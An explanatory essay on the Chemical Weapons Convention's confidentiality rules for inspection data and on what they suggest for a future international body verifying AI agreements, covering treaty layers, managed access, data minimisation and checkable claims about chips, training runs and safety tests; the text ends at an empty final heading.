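# Confidentiality Rules for Arms Control Inspection Data and Their Use for Proprietary AI Models

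## What inspectors learn and why it needs protection

Confidentiality rules in arms control set out what inspectors may look at, who may read what they bring back, and what happens if some of it leaks. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since April 1997, has detailed ones. Its member states give up chemical weapons and accept inspections, including at ordinary commercial factories, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Some researchers and governments want a similar body to check agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Its inspectors would also come across secrets, and whether rules written for chemical plants could protect those secrets is an open question.

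Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes and also a starting material for mustard gas. An inspector visiting a plant that makes it must check that the plant makes no chemical weapons, that its output matches what the government declared, and that nobody has diverted any of it. She walks the production line, compares the declared tonnage with batch records and stock, and may take a sample. The batch records show the temperatures, pressures and yields that the company spent years improving, and the dispatch notes show its customers. Anyone who knows how much raw material goes into a tonne can estimate what a tonne costs to make. None of this information is evidence of a weapon, but she could hardly do her job without seeing some of it.

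### How the treaty produces data

The CWC binds states, and it applies to companies only through their own governments' laws. Each member state has a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. The thiodiglycol company reports its production to that office, which includes the figures in the country's declaration and sends it to the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat is the OPCW's staff, led by a Director-General. States file declarations when they join and every year afterward, covering old weapons stocks, weapons factories and civilian industry.

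Inspectors from the Secretariat then check the declarations on site. Most visits are routine, but a suspected violator can also face a "challenge inspection". According to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, this is possible within 12 hours of notification (the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects nuclear sites). After each visit the team writes a report. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex (OPCW, *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*) allows that report to contain only facts relevant to compliance.

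Two political bodies oversee the Secretariat. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, approves the confidentiality rules and receives a yearly report from the Director-General on how the staff have applied them. A smaller Executive Council supervises the work between the Conference's sessions. Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, members routinely receive one another's declarations and general reports on the results of verification, because each government wants to judge for itself whether the others are complying with the treaty.

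Verification data means everything the body receives, observes, measures or produces along this route. The OPCW (2017) Policy on Confidentiality, which contains the detailed rules for putting the Annex into practice, interprets this very broadly. It includes documents, photographs and samples, even traces of chemicals in dust and filters. It also includes false information and anything a person perceives merely by being on site, and even an inspector's clothes could become a source of information. The Policy anticipates that the OPCW will encounter more sensitive material during verification than it ordinarily receives from states.

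How the rules treat a piece of information depends partly on its connection to the treaty. At the thiodiglycol plant, the annual tonnage is plainly the OPCW's business. The reactor temperature is not, but the state may choose to show it to explain an odd figure, or the inspector may notice it on a dial. The state may also decline to give access to a neighbouring production line for an unrelated product. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality has separate categories for these cases, but states that people will often have to decide on the spot which one applies. It is fairly clear, though, that inspectors must not record unrelated things they learn by accident.

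### Disclosure against secrecy

A state has to disclose enough to show that it is keeping the treaty, but if disclosure would expose valuable secrets, it may refuse inspections or never join. Confidentiality rules are meant to let inspectors verify compliance while protecting those secrets.

The OPCW says in its Policy that disclosure and secrecy are "not necessarily in conflict", because a government that trusts the OPCW to protect what it learns will be more willing to admit inspectors. That seems right for much of the material. A company, for example, has less reason to hide its customer list from an inspector who will not write it down and could not lawfully pass it on.

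Protecting secrets is harder to reconcile with verification when the secret is also the proof of compliance. The best evidence of what a chemical reactor makes, for example, may be the exact recipe. An inspector must either see the recipe or accept weaker evidence and be less certain. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex lets a state take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its secrets, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. A state may not use a confidentiality marking to conceal a violation. In practice, the two sides negotiate what the inspector may see, an arrangement known as managed access. But these provisions do not settle how much certainty is enough, and probably no general rule could.

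Governments have failed before to agree on how many inspections to allow. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave each side opportunities to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so the episode does not prove that fear of espionage alone prevented the wider ban. It does suggest that good confidentiality rules can make inspections less risky for the inspected government, but cannot determine how much doubt a government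 should accept.

The same article applies the argument to AI, using an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Its central claim is that fixing one verification problem can worsen another. More monitoring gives more assurance but also exposes more secrets. Limiting that exposure leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more monitoring. Better analysis software helps detect cheating, but it also lets an inspector infer more about unrelated matters from the same data. This is a problem for confidentiality rules in general, because a record that looked harmless when a state handed it over may reveal a good deal to someone with better tools a few years later.

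### Three harms

"Damage from a leak" covers several different things, and a rule that deals well with one may do little about another.

Commercial loss is the most familiar harm from disclosure. A rival who learns the thiodiglycol plant's yields and customers can copy its process or undercut its price. The loss affects one company, and accountants can at least try to estimate it.

A leak of inspection data can harm a state's national security. The CWC's confidentiality duties extend to military sites, where an inspector might learn the layout of a base or what protective equipment the troops have. The state may not find out for years that an adversary has the information, and by then compensation would do little to repair the harm.

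The spread of a dangerous capability is a different kind of harm. An inspector at a former weapons factory could learn how its chemists made a nerve agent stable enough to store. If a terrorist group obtained that information, the victims might live in a country that had no part in the inspection, and the inspected state and its companies might suffer nothing.

The CWC's tests for confidentiality fit the first two harms better than the spread of weapons knowledge. Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, information is confidential if the state it concerns marks it so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the treaty. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality directs him to consider harm to companies and individual citizens too, along with any selective advantage that a leak might give to a person, a firm or another state.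 He must weigh these factors against the needs of verification and the benefits of publishing general information. The tests cover the spread of weapons knowledge only indirectly, as damage to the treaty or an advantage to somebody. For chemical weapons this may not matter much, since a state that once made nerve agents has its own reasons to mark the recipe as confidential. It could matter more for AI, where a developer might willingly publish something that other countries consider dangerous.

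### What an AI inspector would hold

An AI verification body would be an international organisation that checks whether states and developers keep an agreement on AI. It could end up with three kinds of material that developers now guard.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly over a huge collection of examples until the model's answers are good. This takes a great deal of computing power and money, but copying the finished numbers takes very little, and whoever copies them can run the model. To use stolen weights, a thief needs computers, but not the reactors, ingredients and skilled staff that a stolen chemical recipe would require. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they have left a provider's control.

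Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, computer code and images. The way companies select and prepare these data is part of what makes one company's model better than another's, and the data may include personal information or licensed material. An inspector would probably also want records of the training, to check how much computing power the developer used. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), this is one of the most promising things to check, because existing techniques for looking inside a model are too weak to prove much about it to an outside party. *Frontier* here means the most advanced models of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting and independent testing for training runs larger than any yet carried out, a threshold it put at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic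 operations. Records detailed enough to confirm such a figure could also show a competitor some of how the developer trains its models.

Evaluation results are the scores, transcripts and findings from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They can embarrass a company, and some are dangerous. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes a job Anthropic advertised for designing tests of what its Claude models can do with chemical weapons and explosives. If a model answers such a test question correctly, the transcript may contain usable weapons advice. If a tester finds a way around the model's safeguards, others could use the record to repeat it. The OPCW would clearly be interested in such results, but Sofi observes that it cannot make a private AI company disclose them, even though it has 193 member states.

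Governments have their own reasons for guarding this material. In June 2026, after reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, the company could not check users' nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A government that objects to foreigners even using a model is unlikely to let a multinational inspection team leave with the model's weights.

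Copying model weights can also cause several kinds of harm at once. A chemical company's customer list is mainly a commercial secret, but a single copied file of weights could deprive the developer of exclusive control of its product, deprive its home state of a military or intelligence advantage, and give a criminal group a capable tool.

### Proposals for an AI verification body

No international AI verification body exists. That was still the position in early December 2026, after a busy autumn of diplomacy.

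The usual proposal is an "IAEA for AI". Wasil explains that in some versions, inspectors would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. He is cautious about the analogy. The IAEA grew out of broad agreement that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and both it and the OPCW depend on the UN Security Council and powerful members for enforcement. Two years after he wrote, there was still no such agreement about AI. Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that countries differ sharply over the risks, particularly richer and poorer ones.

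The clearest call from governments came on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China, whose developers matter most, did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. In July, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that 29 countries had signed a treaty to set up that organisation, which China will host. Founding an organisation for cooperation does not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a developer.

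Washington and Beijing have been talking directly about AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims, which did not include inspection. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives them as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgement in control and opening a channel for warnings about serious incidents.

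AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi accepted the principle at their meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent did not say how this would be checked. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks, but announced no major breakthrough. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

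Other steps that autumn were national or exploratory. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement. His government had earlier suggested placing external evaluators inside AI laboratories. Two days later, six US companies met White House officials and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those auditors will see some of the same secrets as an international inspector would, but no treaty governs what they do with that information. The UN General Assembly plans to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December.

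Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time. They say that AI companies in the two countries do not yet give their own governments the information that even an incident hotline would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the hotline could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

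## Writing the confidentiality rules before inspections begin

The thiodiglycol company will want to know who may read its batch records before it shows them to an inspector, and its government will want to know before it ratifies a treaty, so some rules have to exist before there are any inspectors. The CWC's negotiators wrote only some of the confidentiality rules into the treaty and left the rest to bodies that could write and revise them later.

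### Five layers of rules

Two short articles contain the basic duties, and the OPCW quotes both near the start of its Policy on Confidentiality. Article VIII.5 requires the organisation to inspect in the least intrusive way that still meets its objectives, request only the information it needs, and take "every precaution" to protect what it learns about civil and military sites. Article VII.6 requires member states to keep confidential any information they receive in confidence from the OPCW, and to use it only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty. The first duty would protect little without the second, because the OPCW routinely passes declarations on to its members.

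The Confidentiality Annex is also part of the treaty, and it turns these duties into tasks for particular people, above all the Director-General. It leaves the most technical matters for later. For example, the OPCW's Annex calls for a classification system with uniform criteria and "the necessary flexibility", but the system itself is in the Policy on Confidentiality, which runs to more than 60 pages and also covers handling, release and breaches. The Director-General's administrative directives and the staff manuals rank below the Policy. A facility agreement can set out what happens to information at a particular site.

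The inspector at the thiodiglycol plant may ask for the reactor temperature under Article VIII.5 only if she needs it to check compliance. The Annex allows the state to mark the figure as confidential. The Policy normally puts detailed process data in the highest of three classes, and a directive specifies how staff must mark and file the page that records the figure. The facility agreement may require that page to stay at the plant.

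| Layer | What it covers | Who adopts it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles VII.6 and VIII.5 | Basic duties of the OPCW and its members | The states that join the treaty | An amendment conference, if no member votes against |
| Confidentiality Annex | Main tasks and rights of the Director-General, staff and states | The states that join the treaty | As above, with a quicker route for some technical changes |
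| Policy on Confidentiality | Classification, handling, release, breach procedure | The Conference of the States Parties | The Conference |
| Directives and manuals | Marking, copying, filing, storage | The Director-General and his staff | The Director-General and his staff, within the Policy |
| Facility agreement | Information at one site | The OPCW and the inspected state, with the Executive Council's approval | The same parties |

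Article XV of the CWC makes the top two layers very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, and a single vote against defeats it. The quicker route for technical changes to the annexes does not apply to the Confidentiality Annex's general principles or to its rules on protecting sites during inspections. The Conference can change the Policy much more easily, by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting if it cannot reach consensus.

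### What the negotiators borrowed

Inspectors had been learning secrets for decades before anyone drafted the CWC. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written during the Geneva talks, looked at how earlier agreements had protected such secrets. The IAEA's statute forbade its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and states could turn down inspectors they did not want. Under the US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed bound to secrecy after their assignment ended, and the host's escorts could impound unsuitable equipment at the point of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a host close "sensitive points" to inspectors, provided that it declared whether any weapons covered by the treaty were inside.

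The negotiators used the IAEA's rules as their main model, according to Feakes's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998), a report on a workshop held a year after the OPCW began work. Greco had reservations about that model because the IAEA tracked three radioactive elements that are fairly easy to detect, while chemical inspectors would have to handle a very large number of substances and intrude much further into ordinary industry. He also found that the IAEA's staff had rarely been accused of misconduct. By 1991 the more common complaint was that the agency told the public too little, which he took as a warning against making the chemical rules too strict.

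France proposed a separate confidentiality annex in 1989 to bring the scattered provisions together. The negotiators accepted the idea, but two years later Greco still found the text fragmentary. It had little on what national authorities must do and was vague about breaches. He suggested that the classification system could go into the annex itself, as an additional guarantee to states. A draft system already divided information into four categories by who could have it: the public, the member states, the Secretariat alone, or nobody outside the inspected site.

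The negotiators left the classification system to be settled later, and the one eventually adopted differed from the 1991 draft. It has three classes based on how much damage a leak would do, and whether a person needs to see a document is a separate question. If the 1991 draft had gone into the treaty, a single government could have blocked its removal.

Detail left out of one layer of rules often has to go into another. Chemical companies strongly supported agreements tailored to each site, but these were expensive to negotiate, and Sweden proposed doing without them. Greco pointed out that the treaty itself would then need more detailed confidentiality rules. However, the Secretariat would have fewer secrets about individual plants to store.

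### From draft to Policy

States began signing the CWC in January 1993, but it could not enter into force until 65 of them had ratified it. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission of signatory states set up the future organisation. Its Expert Group on Confidentiality, under Antony Taubman of Australia, wrote the Policy in pieces over several sessions. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) combined these pieces into a single draft, dated 23 June.

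The disagreements in that report are about what happens after a leak. India had reservations about the rules for the Confidentiality Commission, which hears disputes over breaches, and several other delegations insisted that the Commission's composition should set no precedent for other OPCW bodies. The experts also left three legal questions open: which country's courts would try a staff member whose immunity the Director-General had lifted, how national law would apply to other people and companies that broke confidentiality, and who would compensate the victims. No delegation had submitted a new proposal on compensation, so the experts sent the subject back to the Secretariat and national governments for study.

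The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Report of the Commission* (1995) records that the Commission nevertheless adopted the draft on 27 July, as amended by one of its working groups, and decided to apply it to its own work with the necessary adaptations. Only 32 states had ratified the treaty by then, and it would not enter into force for almost two years, so the staff had a long time to get used to the rules before the first inspectors went out. The Commission had been less careful about sequence that April, when, according to OPCW records, it began applying a media policy before adopting the confidentiality policy that was supposed to accompany it.

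The Conference of the States Parties adopted the Policy on 16 May 1997, within weeks of the treaty's entry into force. That month it also appointed the 20 members of the Confidentiality Commission, according to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). The members had to ask the Conference whether the parties to a dispute or the OPCW should pay for the proceedings, and the Conference did not approve the Commission's detailed working rules until its third session, in November 1998. By May 1998, Feakes reports, inspectors had carried out almost 200 inspections in 25 countries, so the unfinished dispute procedure evidently did not stop governments from admitting them.

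The OPCW applied the new Policy strictly in its first year. Participants at the workshop heard that this was deliberate, to convince governments and the chemical industry that their secrets were safe. Several OPCW staff attended, so this favourable account of its motives is not entirely independent. As a result of the strict approach, the OPCW could not openly name two more states that had declared possessing chemical weapons, and some participants thought that this damaged its credibility. Still, a new organisation can relax a strict rule later but cannot retrieve a disclosed secret. Participants also heard that confidentiality had become much less contentious at the IAEA over the years, because states had come to trust the agency with their information.

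### Two rounds of amendments

Any member state or the Director-General may propose a change to the Policy. The Director-General forwards it through the Executive Council to the Conference. If the Conference approves, the Director-General must amend his or her directives without delay and tell all staff about the change. Staff should receive training within three months if possible.

The first substantial revision took more than five years. According to the OPCW (2005) decision, it began in February 2000, when the Executive Council asked the Confidentiality Commission to review the Policy. The Commission made its recommendations in January 2001 and endorsed the Secretariat's drafting in October 2003, and the Conference adopted the result in November 2005. Much of the revision was administrative. The drafters of 1995 had not known which office would run the system, so they had written "designated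 confidentiality unit" throughout. The amendments replaced this with the Office of Confidentiality and Security. They also made a separate office, Internal Oversight, responsible for auditing, so that the people who ran the system would not audit their own work.

The second revision was quicker. A task force had advised the Director-General to update the Policy to reflect current practice and information technology. He reported to the members in June 2017, and the Conference adopted the changes that November. The formal steps were the same as in 2005, so procedure alone cannot explain the earlier delay.

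Until OPCW (2017) amended the Policy, its definition of computer material still mentioned "disks, tapes and diskettes", and its definition of audio-visual material included film negatives. The amendments also made clear that the duties of staff applied to consultants and contractors, and they extended the rights of inspected states to countries hosting fact-finding missions and other visits that are not formally inspections. Yet the Policy's general definition of information has not needed changes since 1995, which suggests that a broad definition of what to protect lasts much longer than a list of the devices that hold it.

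Neither revision settled the legal questions left open in 1995. The current Policy tells states to make sure someone can prosecute a staff member who has lost immunity, but leaves them to work out which country has jurisdiction. It still does not prescribe how a state should provide compensation and, in almost the same words as the experts' report, says that bilateral agreements could cover this. If drafters put off a difficult question until after inspections begin, it will probably stay open for a long time.

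### What an interim AI body would need first

An interim AI verification body would probably be in a similar position to the Preparatory Commission, with a small staff working for governments that had agreed on a text but not yet ratified it. It could also adopt draft rules and apply them to itself. But the Commission had almost two years to practise before any inspections took place, while an AI body might receive a developer's evaluation results in its first month. Its decision to apply the rules to itself would also not be enough to make a leak a crime in any country.

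The OPCW's experience suggests a fairly short set of rules that should bind everyone involved before the body accepts its first confidential file:

- The body may request only what it needs, and every participating government may use what it receives only to check the agreement. Governments could sign a brief separate agreement to this effect while the main treaty awaits ratification.
- Everyone with access, including contractors, signs a secrecy agreement that continues after the job ends.
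- Staff give every file the strictest protection until its owner accepts something less. OPCW inspectors already do this when a state shows them sensitive information without classifying it.
- A named official approves access and keeps a record of it, and somebody outside that official's office audits the record.
- The body returns or destroys what it holds on an agreed date, and also if the treaty never enters into force.
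- At least one country, most obviously the host, has the power to prosecute a staff member who leaks, and the body has agreed in advance when it will lift immunity.

The last of these is the most debatable, since the OPCW began inspections without fully settling jurisdiction. The case for settling jurisdiction early is stronger for AI, because copied model weights are easier for a thief to use than a chemical recipe. An interim body would also be unable to reassure developers by pointing to a record of keeping secrets.

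The body can write some other rules later. A strict default lets it manage for a while without several classes of secrecy. It can also postpone the detailed procedure for disputes, and a media policy if it publishes nothing about individual developers in the meantime. Compensation is harder to postpone, because a developer may refuse to hand over anything valuable without it. The body could reduce that problem by having its staff read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises. OPCW inspectors often do this with a plant's most sensitive papers, which then never enter the Secretariat's files.

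Governments writing the permanent treaty will have to decide which of these confidentiality rules to put in it. If a rule is in the treaty, states and developers know what they are accepting, and a later majority at a conference cannot easily loosen it after they have handed over their secrets. But a conference also cannot easily fix a rule that becomes outdated, and AI changes faster than chemical engineering. A treaty that protected only "model weights" might not cover a smaller model trained to imitate the original.

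The treaty should contain the basic duties, the owner's right to mark information as confidential, the personal duty of secrecy and the rules on prosecution, because none of them depends on a particular technology. Confidentiality classes and release procedures can go in a policy that the members may amend. Anything that names a device, a file format or a method of encryption should go in directives below the policy, because even the OPCW's amendable Policy still referred to diskettes until 2017. Developers might reasonably object that this leaves too much to a later vote, so the treaty could provide that any weakening of the policy applies only to information received afterwards, unless the owner of the older information agrees.

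## Limiting what inspectors see and take away

The CWC's first safeguard is to limit what inspectors collect, an approach known in privacy law as data minimisation. Secrecy agreements and locked cabinets protect only information that has already been collected. Data minimisation affects every step of an inspection, from the Director-General's instructions to the final report.

### Before the tour

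Suppose the thiodiglycol plant is in Britain. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before its team reaches a plant of this kind, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that may face inspection. The two to four inspectors carry a mandate, signed by the Director-General, that names the site and lists their aims. Here they would aim to check the declared figures and confirm that the plant is not secretly producing weapons agents and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol for weapons. They should request only what serves these aims. British officials also check the team's instruments against a list of approved equipment.

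Companies do not declare their manufacturing processes, so inspectors arrive knowing very little about how the plant works. The company gives them a briefing of up to three hours, in which it can say what it considers confidential. The inspectors then propose which areas to visit and in what order, and all sides discuss the plan.

A facility agreement can settle much of this in advance. The 1991 draft of the Confidentiality Annex, as Greco described it, already required these agreements to contain "specific and detailed arrangements" for protecting secrets. Under the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, the inspected state, the plant and the team use the negotiations to decide how much access each inspector will have and how the team will treat the most sensitive papers. Agreeing on this early means less time lost to disputes over access during a routine inspection, which can last no more than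 96 hours at a plant like this one.

### What the inspector may see

As mentioned earlier, the OPCW Policy treats information differently according to its connection to the treaty. The first of its three classes is information that the OPCW needs for its work or that states must provide. At the thiodiglycol plant, most of it goes into a calculation known as a mass balance. Everything that came in or was already there has to equal everything that went out or is still there:

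opening stock + production + purchases = sales + use on site + waste and losses + closing stock

If a plant began the year with 20 tonnes and made 500, it has 520 tonnes to account for. If it sold 480 and lost 5 as waste, 35 should be left. If the inspectors found only 20 tonnes in the tanks, the company would have to explain the missing 15. The UK government tells companies to expect this check for the previous three calendar years. The calculation doesn't use customers' names, but they appear on the invoices, and an inspector looking for diversion has good reason to check some of them.

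The second class is information unrelated to the treaty that the inspector learns by accident, such as the reactor temperature or an overheard remark about next year's prices. She must not pass it on, even to other members of her own team. If it was recorded on camera or in a notebook, the OPCW must return the record to the inspected state or destroy it under that state's supervision.

The third class is unrelated information that the state refuses to disclose, such as the workings of a neighbouring production line. Inspectors must respect a legitimate refusal, so the two sides use managed access to establish that the line makes nothing forbidden. The UK government suggests removing unrelated papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It also describes "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose, for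 example, one building or one filing cabinet to examine. The company can keep most of its site closed, but hiding a violation is risky because it cannot know which part the inspectors will choose.

The British guide advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests. If a company withholds so many records that the team cannot complete the mass balance, the team can record an "uncertainty". This is very rare, and it suggests to every other member state that the country may be breaking the treaty. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

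### What the inspector may take away

Sensitive papers such as process diagrams, site plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant, but then the OPCW's analysts in The Hague cannot look at them again if a doubt arises later.

For everything else, the team gives the state a list and copies of what it has gathered. The Policy presumes that any item not among them is irrelevant to the inspection. The team may not take information off the site without the state's consent if the state considers it confidential and has received no copy of it. At the end of an inspection in Britain, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents without the company's agreement.

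Because dust and clothing can also carry information off the site, the OPCW allows physical measures to prevent this. Inspectors may have to clean their equipment again, change clothes before or after a task, or leave personal belongings outside. Contaminated equipment can go to the Secretariat under a joint seal to be decontaminated, in front of the state's representative if the state asks. Inspectors can also leave behind a detachable part that carries unrelated information. If nothing else works, the whole instrument stays at the site. None of these measures may delay or obstruct the inspection.

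Under the British guide, samples preferably stay on site. Plant staff take them while the inspectors watch, and analysis takes place there if facilities exist. A sample sent to an outside laboratory might reveal information about other products, so the OPCW requires laboratories to sign secrecy agreements and to destroy or return what is left.

The inspectors draft their report within 24 hours of finishing their work and include only facts relevant to compliance. The company can point out mistakes or sensitive business information and suggest changes. But if the team still maintains after full consultation that a piece of information is relevant, the OPCW Policy does not allow the state to object to its inclusion in the preliminary findings. Otherwise a state could remove evidence of a violation by declaring it irrelevant. This leaves inspectors to decide what counts as relevant, which a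 nervous state may dislike, but the state can still choose how strictly the OPCW must guard the information the state provided.

### Trial inspections and later experience

Governments tested some of these ideas before they finished the treaty, in trial inspections on their own territory. Britain carried out four at military sites using random selective access. Greco reports that Britain concluded inspectors could work effectively without learning confidential information, even where nuclear weapons were stored. In other trials, governments found technical means of inspecting ammunition depots without compromising their secrets. East Germany proposed inspecting in stages, each more intrusive than the last and used only if the earlier ones had not settled the matter. The United States tried this method twice.

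These results are encouraging, but Britain was testing its own proposed method on its own bases. A trial among colleagues can show that inspectors can work around a covered object, but it is much weaker evidence of what a trained spy on the team might learn from the shape under the cover. Several trial reports also stressed that confidentiality problems were easiest to solve when inspectors and hosts cooperated, and cooperation would not be guaranteed in a dispute.

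Britain now receives about ten OPCW inspections a year, and the UK government reports that most finish without incident or unresolved issues. This is good evidence that the procedure is workable, but weaker evidence that companies lose no secrets, because a firm whose process turns up in a competitor's factory may never discover how it got there. According to the guide, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has been tested only in exercises for the hardest case, an inspection prompted by real suspicion.

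### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have created an organisation to carry out visits and investigations, and they borrowed heavily from the CWC. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) sets out the draft confidentiality rules as they stood in early 2000. Much of the wording was almost identical to the CWC's, including the duty to be as unintrusive as possible and the need-to-know principle, but some of the rules were stricter. The new organisation could not have handled any confidential information until its members had approved the whole confidentiality system, and it would have kept records of who had read what for ten years.

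Negotiators mark disputed text with square brackets. By February 2000, only four sets remained in the confidentiality article and six in its annex. One open question was whether to remove all confidential information from every visit report before other members received it. Pearson and Sims thought the negotiators had made good progress.

The protocol failed anyway. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put national security and business secrets at risk and do little to improve confidence that states were complying. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, lists commercial confidentiality among the disputes that sank the talks, along with biodefence programmes and export controls. He also points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The factory around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

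Better drafting probably could not have removed that problem. An inspector can learn a lot about a chemical plant by adding up the tonnes of material, but a tiny culture of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so no mass balance would show that a small sample was missing. Inspectors of biological sites would have had to look more closely at the processes, so companies would have revealed more while the inspections gave weaker assurance. The evidence was poor even though the confidentiality rules meant to accompany it were nearly complete.

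### Three AI rules and the least evidence for each

An AI agreement would therefore need rules that inspectors can check without seeing too much. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. The paper, published in late November, days after the Shenzhen summit, is meant to support dialogue between the two countries.

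The table applies the same idea to three possible rules. A "fingerprint" here is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

| Rule | Least data that would show compliance | What the body does not need |
|---|---|---|
| No more than an agreed number of advanced chips at a site | The types of chip, and a declared total that inspectors check by sampling | What the chips are computing, and for whom |
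| Developers declare training runs above a threshold | Each site's computing capacity; the dates, chips and total operations of each declared run; evidence that other work did not conceal a run | Model weights, training data, the model's design |
| Developers carry out a safety test before deployment | The tested model's fingerprint; the name of the test, who ran it and when; evidence that the deployed model is the same one | Model weights, test transcripts, detailed scores |

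The cap on chips is the easiest to check. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative note that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. This is a drawback for some purposes, but here it protects the company, and the inspector can still count chips with the screens switched off.

An inspector need not open every server. If a site has 1,200 servers and 60 of them secretly contain more chips than the company declared, opening 60 at random gives her about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. Her report could state that the site is under the cap without giving the exact number.

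*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. A company could bring in extra chips the day after a visit or put them in an undeclared building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats hidden facilities as detectable if they have the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That figure rests on a single analysis, and the paper does not establish how small a facility must be to escape notice.

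Training runs are harder to check because inspectors have to rule out undeclared ones. At small sites, they can use a chip count to do this. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold mentioned earlier, would therefore keep 1,000 of these chips busy for a little over three years, even at full speed. An inspector who visits once a year and counts 1,000 chips can conclude, without seeing records of what the site did, that it has not completed such a run alone since her last visit. She would still have to make sure that it had not shared the work with other sites.

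With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about a month at 40% of top speed. The chip count alone can't settle the question in this case, so the inspector needs some evidence of how the company used the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints and times for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector could later ask the company to show that its declared work matches these records. In principle she would keep only the fingerprints, though the company might have to disclose more about any job she chose to check. Training logs could answer some of the same questions but would reveal more secrets.

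The information the body needs about the safety test depends on the wording of the rule. If developers only have to carry out a test, the body does not need the score. If they have to pass it, the body needs to know whether they did. But if the test has to be good enough to reveal dangerous abilities, somebody independent must examine how the developer ran it, and the short list in the table is not enough. The United Nations considers that developers' own reports do not replace outside verification.

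Inspectors also need to know, after the test, whether the model they tested is the one offered to customers. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm this. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, and that modern cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing weights or data. A fingerprint would help only if the company could not run one model for the inspector and another for the public.

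The OPCW's physical measures would also need some changes for AI. At a chemical plant, inspectors leave an instrument behind only as a last resort. At a data centre, they should probably do so routinely with any device that has been connected to the developer's computers, because a storage drive could carry a whole model, far more than the traces of a secret that a contaminated glove can carry.

### Whether more assurance means fewer secrets

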